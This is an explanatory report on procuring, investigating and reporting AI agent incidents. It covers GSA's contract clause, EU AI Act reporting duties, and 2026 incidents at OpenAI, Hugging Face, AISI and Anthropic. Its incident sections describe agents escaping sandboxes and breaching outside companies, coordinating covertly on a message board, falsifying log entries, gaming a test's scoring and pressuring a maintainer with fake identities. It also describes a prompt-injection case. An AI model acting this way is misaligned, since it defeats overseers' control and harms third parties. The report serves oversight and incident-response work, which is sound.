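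The four roles clarified each party's duties but also required contractors to classify every company behind a product. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026), concluded that AI systems and their providers' standard terms might still be unable to meet the obligations. BSA, a software trade group, wanted GSA to exempt companies that supply services based on language models unless they build and run custom systems for the government. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may not have a contract with a federal contractor that uses its model, or even know that the contractor is using it.

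### From draft to binding clause

Comments closed on August 3. GSA received more than 75 over the summer, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On September 28 it issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets its buyers depart from its published regulations immediately. The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations within its scope on October 19. It will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation, which requires another round of public comment. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause expressly covers agentic systems and that GSA planned to add it to its main supply schedule in a November 6 update.

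| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Suppliers' suppliers | Contractor answers for every direct or indirect provider | Four roles, each with its own flow-down clause | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data in AI work |
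| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handles government data | Incidents affecting the model that may affect government data |
| Cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and due only after notice and a failure to fix | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), metadata and logs no longer count as "data outputs", one of the two kinds of government data. This is the most important change for anyone who needs records, because an agency can't simply claim the logs as its own property, as it could have under the March draft. It has to rely instead on the separate duty to provide an audit trail.

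MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes that duty. A system that uses reasoning, retrieval or agentic steps must provide a summary of the steps it records in three places: the user interface, if there is one, a documented programming interface, and an administrative audit trail available through the programming interface. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. That limit is sensible, and access through a programming interface is useful because an agency could copy the trail into its own store every few minutes.

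The words "steps it records" weaken the clause, because a system that records little has little to summarise. An agency that wants records of approvals, refused calls and full arguments still has to ask for them in its own order. Neither MeriTalk's nor FedScoop's summary of the clause mentions the 90-day duty to preserve logs, so an agency should write its own retention term unless it has found one in the clause.

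The incident-reporting requirement also has a gap. It covers security incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, so it might not cover an agent that pays the wrong person without leaking or altering any data. Contractors must separately report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, but only once they have "actual knowledge" of them, so a contractor that doesn't check for violations may not have to report them.

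The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause, though it now has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. To show compliance, it can use flow-down terms, written assurances from those subcontractors and a record of its checks. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor using someone else's model may still depend on that provider to learn of incidents and changes. A signed assurance doesn't remove that dependence, but the contractor can sue a subcontractor that breaks it.

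### M-25-22 and the EU model clauses

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memorandum on how federal agencies should buy AI. It directs them to prevent vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, to avoid dependence on one supplier, and to monitor systems after purchase. Buyers must turn these aims into contract terms. GSA's clause contains such terms, including deadlines and file formats that a contractor must meet to avoid breaching the contract.

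The Coalition for Government Procurement complained that the March draft went beyond the memorandum's objectives. It had a good case on foreign components, because the memorandum calls for agencies to maximise their use of American AI, while the March draft banned any component made or controlled by a non-US entity. The June revision returned to "maximise". The complaint is weaker on incident notices and audit trails, since an agency can hardly monitor a system whose records it never receives.

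The EU model contractual clauses for AI are closer to the hospital's needs. The European Commission's online community for public buyers published an updated set in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary. The high-risk version turns the AI Act's requirements, including automatic logging, into contractual obligations to the buyer. A buyer can therefore enforce those requirements without waiting for a regulator, and can adopt the clauses before the Act's duties begin.

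The hospital's accounts agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but the hospital could still use the stricter logging terms, though it would have to add a good deal to them. The model clauses supplement a contract and leave payment, liability and governing law to the main agreement. Because they follow the AI Act, the hospital would also need to add approvals and refusals. GSA's clause is more specific about the steps an agent takes and about the 72 hours. A European buyer could reasonably start from the EU text, add GSA's requirement for an audit trail available through a programming interface, and write the fields and remedies itself.

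### Whether procurement changes what suppliers do

GSA and its suppliers both influenced the final terms. Suppliers must now provide an audit trail that some of them said the market could not yet deliver, but they won a narrower scope, a cap on costs and the exclusion of logs from government data. Nvidia had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final flow-down rule roughly adopts that principle. GSA had to compromise on logs despite its size, so other buyers will probably have to as well.

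The threat to leave the market is harder to assess, because the companies and trade groups that made it had an interest in weaker terms. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that, after the final version appeared, the Alliance for Digital Innovation still saw areas that "could hamper technology companies from participating". Palantir had earlier called for GSA to withdraw the rule.

The one clear case of a supplier refusing a government's terms concerned permitted uses of a model, not logs. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Defense Department reportedly insisted that Anthropic allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". After the dispute, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology. GSA's March draft contained a similar licence for "any lawful Government purpose", which the June revision narrowed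 to the purposes of each contract.

By late October Anthropic was selling to the government on a larger scale. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports a 40% discount for federal, state, local and tribal bodies, announced eight days after the clause took effect. It also mentions a 27-month agreement with OpenAI. This is some evidence against a mass exit among the largest suppliers, which can spread the cost of compliance over many customers. A small vendor with one federal contract might decide that the paperwork isn't worth it. It would probably just not bid, so no one would record its exit.

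A contract term that changes a supplier's product for one buyer may not change it for everyone. Anthropic's earlier agreement with GSA covered Claude for Government as well as its ordinary business version. If a company builds an audit trail into the product all its customers use, they could all benefit from GSA's bargaining, but a hospital in Ireland gains nothing from a trail that exists only in the government edition. The clause has been in force for less than two months, so it is too early to tell which approach is more common.

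The hospital doesn't have GSA's bargaining power. A vendor that earns €15,000 a year from the hospital will not renegotiate its agreement with a model provider for that customer, and may refuse to change its standard contract at all. Several hospitals buying together would have a better chance. GSA's March draft used the same principle. It defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, so a small agency would have received the same terms as a large department.

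A small buyer acting alone can still choose an agent that already offers detailed action traces, as some of those studied by Staufer and colleagues did, without having to negotiate for them. The hospital can also keep its own records at the points it controls, such as the accounts software and the bank. If the vendor still won't promise usable logs, the hospital can narrow the agent's job, as IMDA advises.

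## Responding to an agent incident and reconstructing it

When the supplier rings to ask for its €48,000, someone at the hospital has to decide within minutes whether to stop the agent, although finding out why it paid the wrong account could take weeks. Incident response has seven steps, which overlap in practice and rely on different records:

| Step | Question to settle | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
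| Detection | Is something wrong? | Alerts, refused and failed calls, network logs, outside complaints |
| Classification | How serious is it, and who takes charge? | The agent's permissions, credentials and recent actions |
| Containment | What has to stop? | A list of running agents, their credentials and any work they passed on |
| Preservation | Which evidence might disappear? | Storage locations, retention periods and who can suspend deletion |
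| Reconstruction | What happened, and why? | Traces, approvals, configurations and other organisations' records |
| Notification | Who has to act, and who has to know? | The accounts, data and outside systems the agent touched |
| Correction | What must change before a restart? | The causes found, tests of the fix and earlier runs to search |

### How agents differ from human intruders

Most security procedures are written for break-ins by a person, but an agent often already has valid credentials from its deployer. A search for signs of intrusion into the hospital's systems would find nothing, because the agent used its own user account to change the bank details and make the payment.

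Agents can also act quickly and in large numbers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), investigators reconstructed 7,677 actions from the busiest day, about one every 11 seconds. The Cloud Security Alliance lists parallel execution, repeated actions and hallucinated log artefacts among the signs of an AI-driven attack. Responders may have to find the real damage among thousands of actions that led nowhere, and they can't assume that everything an agent logged actually happened.

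Responders can use a human thief's likely motive to guess where to look next, but this works less well with agents. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Stopping one agent may not end the incident. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that on July 19, agents built on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to remove both the agent and anything it left behind.

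Agents are in one respect easier to investigate than people, because the deployer may hold a record of the agent's instructions, tool calls and written reasoning, and may be able to run the same version again under the same conditions.

### Detection and classification

Deployers learn of agent incidents from their own alerts, outsiders' complaints or later searches of stored records. The hospital's payment broke none of the agent's rules, so the supplier's call is the first warning. Because a call about a late payment sounds routine, accounts staff need to know that a complaint about a payment the agent made should reach the incident responder the same day.

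Refused and failed calls can provide an earlier warning, because an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions may eventually find one that works.

Responders have to judge severity before they know the cause, so they should base it on what the agent has done and what it can still reach. At the hospital, this means checking every change of bank details since staff last verified them. A single change might be a one-off forgery, but five in a week would suggest more money is about to be paid out. Had the bank blocked the €48,000 payment, the event would have been a near miss, but the hospital would still need the same records because the next payment might go through.

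Classification also determines who takes charge. Fraud would normally go to the finance department, a hijacked account to the security team and a software fault to the vendor. The hospital's payment could have resulted from any of these, so each team could reasonably assume another was handling it. One named person should be responsible for the case until the cause is clear. After July, OpenAI similarly acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

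### Containment and preservation

The hospital should ring its bank first, since the bank may still be able to recall the payment. It should then cut off the agent's access and cancel any payments still in the queue. Removing only the payment tool would let the agent go on matching invoices, but if a planted instruction is still in its memory, it could change more suppliers' details. Stopping the agent completely is safer until the hospital can rule that out.

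Shutting down an agent's machine can also destroy evidence by erasing temporary files and anything held in memory. Responders can avoid much of this loss by revoking the agent's credentials, then copying the machine's state before shutting it down. If the agent can still do harm without credentials, they should shut the machine down at once and accept the loss.

Investigators then need to preserve the records before they are routinely deleted. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that the provider would store nothing by default. If the supplier took five weeks to notice the missing payment, a provider with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the prompts.

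Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They would also allow longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can make purchases. An agent that pays invoices belongs in that group.

### Working out the causes

Ezell and colleagues adapted their method from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three categories:

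| Category | What it covers | Possible cause at the hospital | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | A new prompt dropped the instruction to query changed bank details | The old and new prompts, and the change log |
| Contextual factors | How someone defined the task, the tools available and the information the agent received | The attachment contained a planted instruction | The attachment and the model's full input |
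| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution | The agent overlooked an unfamiliar sender's address | The trace, including any written reasoning |

"Cognitive" here describes an agent's observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. An incident can have several causes at once. For example, the scaffolding might have failed to filter out a planted instruction, and the model might then have treated it as a genuine request. The hospital could block such attachments, and the vendor could improve its filter.

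To test these explanations, investigators need activity logs of every component's inputs and outputs, including those of filters and any second model that checks the first. System documentation should include the exact version and a record of changes. Information about tools should cover their permissions, their errors and their state before, during and after the agent used them. For the hospital, this state includes the supplier's record as it stood before 10:14.

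Much of this material is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain redacted logs, the model and system versions, non-sensitive settings and basic facts about the tools. The company would keep the complete logs and change records for investigators. In serious cases, it might also give them secure access to the scaffolding code or the model so that they could rerun the incident.

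The paper uses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak to show why a public summary is not enough to reconstruct an incident. A malicious email could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. An outsider can't tell from the public advisories whether the model failed to recognise the hidden command as malicious or recognised it and complied anyway. Better detection might solve only the first problem.

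The framework is less helpful with failures of management. The paper describes an aviation scheme with separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but the framework's three categories for agents include neither. This makes it hard to classify a hospital's decision to send one clerk 300 approval requests a day, or a responder's decision to let an agent continue after seeing an alert. Investigators should add a category for human decisions, because one such decision was central to the largest agent incident of 2026.

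### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. These are the main events in OpenAI's account:

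| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders discover the compromise and take the server offline |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
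| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

On June 27 the incident was detected but misclassified. The tool had detected a sweep of network ports, and responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps the sweep looked normal for a hacking test. But tracing the alert to a test did not show that the test was under control, and the agents had gained administrator access the previous evening.

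According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication when they dealt with the compromise on July 5 and 6. The on-call staff had identified the board a week earlier, and another internal team had seen agents using one in late May. OpenAI apparently had no case file that brought these observations together.

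The July 5 response was more thorough. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the paths the agents had used. On July 6 three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, which would have suggested that the fix worked. About 35 hours later an attempt succeeded. The agents later exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same server to reach Hugging Face. Fixing one route was a weak reason to restart the agents, because they had spent weeks looking for any route out.

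Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the intrusion, since the intrusion came from later runs and a different flaw. But checking the server's administrator accounts that day would probably have exposed the compromise eight days sooner, and OpenAI might then have questioned whether to run the test at all. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

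### How the two companies made the connection

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

At 12:03 on July 19, an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report mentions no tampering with that tool, but investigators would have to check the tool's records before relying on them.

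The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Neither company's records had been enough on their own. If OpenAI had deleted the account's files to clean up quickly, it might have taken longer to recognise its own agents.

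Containment took much longer than attribution. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the message board. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used a model from the research model's family, but on July 29 it found and stopped another version. According to OpenAI's later account of its security measures, it also paused some frontier model runs in its research clusters, including those that could execute code. Stopping every workload requires an accurate inventory of what is running, which OpenAI evidently did not have.

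### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a response that also relied heavily on AI. A language model sorted security signals and helped flag the compromise. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which probably fixed a gap, since the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend.

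The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. They used AI agents to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours rather than the usual days. Reading that many events by hand would have slowed the response badly, but NIST's current guide to incident response does not assume that defenders use AI (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*).

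Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

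A safeguard that accepted any claim to be investigating an attack would be easy to get around, so the refusals are a poor argument against safeguards, and Hugging Face did not treat them as one. Providers could instead approve incident responders in advance. Until they do this reliably, it makes sense to follow Hugging Face's advice and test a capable model that you can run yourself before an incident happens. Few hospitals could run a model of that size, so the hospital might ask its security contractor which model the contractor would use.

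In late July Hugging Face published a fuller timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its figure of about 17,600 recovered actions. The actions ran from July 9 to July 13, and the company grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to an excerpt skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators reconstructed the actions from logs the agents left on an outside code sandbox. The total includes only the actions they could recover, and another intruder might leave no such logs.

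Hugging Face inferred from these actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Investigators who later read the agents' written reasoning concluded instead that the agents already had a way to generate the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hugging Face could tell from the actions which systems it had to repair, but investigators needed the reasoning to understand why the agents had chosen those systems.

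### The METR and Redwood investigation

That second conclusion comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR and Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

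They spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the planned two, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and each visit led to substantial revisions. They interviewed nine researchers but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved.

The extra visits mattered because the investigators' first set of transcripts was too narrow. OpenAI had selected these transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't show how many agents used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

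To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a copy of the board and looked for the run that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But most transcripts lacked some of their agent's activity, partly because the computing environments had been reset, so the set captured only a little over 90% of it.

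The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators devised a way to estimate them. Estimated times make it harder to establish which of two agents did something first or whether one copied the other. Recording the time of each action as it happened would have avoided this problem.

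Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified entries. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs visible to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different copy of the record, or if OpenAI's search missed the cases the outside investigators found. Either way, important entries need checking against a second record.

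Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators found no case of deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it. A model from another company would have been a useful check, if it did not refuse to read the material.

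### Scope and redaction

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, including one that OpenAI had asked the investigators to add. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI investigated and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The agreed period began on June 26, but nearly all the data came from July 7 or later, so of the two reports, only OpenAI's covers the decision of June 27. An outside security company, CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI and validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

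OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report.

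In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The disclosure is to their credit, but it also shows the limits of an investigation that depends on the company's invitation.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt given to the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarise the prompt: OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Without the full text, an outsider can't test whether different wording would have changed the agents' behaviour, which is one of the first questions an investigator using Ezell and colleagues' framework would ask.

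### The AISI and Anthropic incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

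AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, the agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It worked with GitHub, which hosts such projects, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

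The response was fast, but the activity had begun on July 25, three days before the alert. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its security team caught the traffic through general monitoring. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had received no alert. After OpenAI's disclosure, it found the incidents by searching the records of 141,006 earlier test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left access open. The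 two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the activity | July 8, with earlier warnings | July 25 | April |
| How it came to light | Alert on July 19 | Alert on July 28 | Search of stored runs from July 23 |
| When testing stopped | Staff began stopping runs after five and a half hours | Within an hour of the alert | On the first day of the search |
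| When affected parties heard | Hugging Face had already found the intrusion; OpenAI confirmed the link on July 20 | Before AISI published its report | July 27, with one organisation still not reached on July 30 |

The comparison slightly favors AISI, because it had 122 runs to stop, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which had taken over parts of OpenAI's systems. But scale does not explain OpenAI's response on June 27, when its staff had an alert, traced it to a test and advised against stopping. A month later, AISI's staff had comparable information and stopped everything, though they had also had a week to read about what had happened at OpenAI.

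Anthropic's search shows the value of keeping old records, since a 30-day retention period would have erased the April runs. Anthropic found the three incidents because it knew what to search for. They involved only six runs, so a random sample of 300 would have had little more than a 1% chance of including one.

Anthropic was slower to notify the affected organisations than to search for the incidents. It identified the incidents on Friday, July 24, and notified the organisations the following Monday. In one incident, the model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The organisation could have replaced those credentials over the weekend if it had known. A first notice can be short, saying only which system the agent reached, when, and which credentials to replace, and the explanation can follow later. The hospital should also warn any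 other supplier whose details the agent changed, even if it doesn't yet know why the change happened. It should check the details by phone, since the email address on file may belong to the fraudster.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new procedure would have required a different decision on June 27. The company now monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If on-call teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Tracing an alert to a known test would no longer be enough to let the test continue. OpenAI says the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

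Even if both limits are met, an hour could pass before anyone pauses a run. At the average rate on the busiest day of the intrusion, agents would complete about 320 actions in that time. OpenAI is working on tools to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and to stop all runs of a particular kind at once. False alarms are the main threat to the new rule, because staff may start clearing alerts too quickly to check them properly. OpenAI should therefore record how each alert was resolved and have someone else review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

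The company is also adding escalation triggers, such as an agent's attempt to get around a boundary or coordinate with agents in other runs without permission. It plans to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Much of this was still under development when the report appeared in August. AISI said in an October 1 update that its security changes were also incomplete, according to the summary on its blog.

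A written plan alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, but those controls did not work well enough when the alert came in June.

Organisations can find such gaps by using Infosecurity Magazine's test, which is to try to explain one recent agent action from existing records. Lowenstein, a law firm that compared the July disclosures, also advises them to trace the agent's external contacts and anything it left behind. The hospital should run the test on a Saturday night, without warning the vendor, and see how long it takes to find someone with the authority to stop the agent.

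## Duties to report agent incidents to authorities and peers

Once the hospital has stopped its agent, its lawyer has to work out whom the hospital must tell, and by when. The duties most likely to apply to the €48,000 payment come from general rules on fraud and personal data. The new AI laws almost certainly don't require the hospital to report it.

### The parts of a reporting rule

A reporting rule has six parts:

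- The reporter is whoever has the duty. If only the vendor must report, what the hospital knows may never reach an authority.
- The trigger is the event that creates the duty. Some rules require actual harm, while others include near misses.
- The clock sets the deadline and the moment it starts running.
- The evidence is what the reporter has to submit or preserve.
- The recipient is the body that reads the report and decides who else may see it.
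- The protection limits how anyone can use the report against the person or company that made it.

Most reporting periods start when the reporting party becomes aware of the event, which gives a company little reason to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching old test runs. Under an awareness rule, it would have faced no reporting deadline if it had never searched.

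Reporting also differs from ordinary cooperation. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, says a developer may also brief a government voluntarily, for example on early findings from its own tests.

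### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats an incident as serious if the system directly or indirectly causes any of these:

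- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses need not be reported. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach that affects people in several member states. The provider may file an incomplete report first if a full one follows. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable", so a provider could lose days if the deployer is slow to notify it.

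Article 73 took effect on August 2, 2026, but the better reading is that it does not yet bind anyone. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the July amendments left the dates of obligations they did not address unchanged. But they did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, to the same 2027 and 2028 dates as the logging duties. On this reading, Annex III has no legal effect without Article 6, though a regulator might argue that a recruitment tool already matches the annex's description.

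Some providers will report to a different authority or report fewer kinds of incident. Those that the AI Office supervises will report to it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of financial firms, which report major technology failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A discriminatory loan decision would still require a report under the AI Act.

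Article 73 requires the provider to investigate after reporting an incident, but the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. A vendor that rewrote its prompt on the first morning and reported on the tenth day could breach this rule. The article does not list what a report must contain. The Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025 for guidance, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft with a reporting template on September 26.

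Article 73 requires national authorities to inform the Commission, and in some cases the bodies that protect fundamental rights, about incidents. Its largest omission is that it does not require anyone to tell the people or companies the incident harmed.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

A separate duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2, 2026.

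The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods. As published in July 2025, it allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Developers that don't sign must still report without undue delay, but they aren't bound by these deadlines. The Commission issued a reporting form on November 4, 2025, which follows the code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop a regulator from using the facts in it.

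It is unclear how far the Act covers incidents during testing, when the main agent incidents of 2026 happened. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covered the internal research model in the Hugging Face intrusion. A regulator could reply that a test that reaches another company's production systems counts as testing in real-world conditions, whatever its designers intended.

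### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

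SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so whether SB 53 would require reporting it depends mainly on the deception provision, and lawyers could argue either way.

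SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. It also gives the public a way to report incidents, which helps when the developer doesn't know about an incident or doesn't want to disclose it.

New York's RAISE Act gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident. It was signed in December 2025, was later amended to follow California's law more closely, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state's reporting duty covers a company that only deploys an agent built on someone else's model.

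### Security and privacy rules

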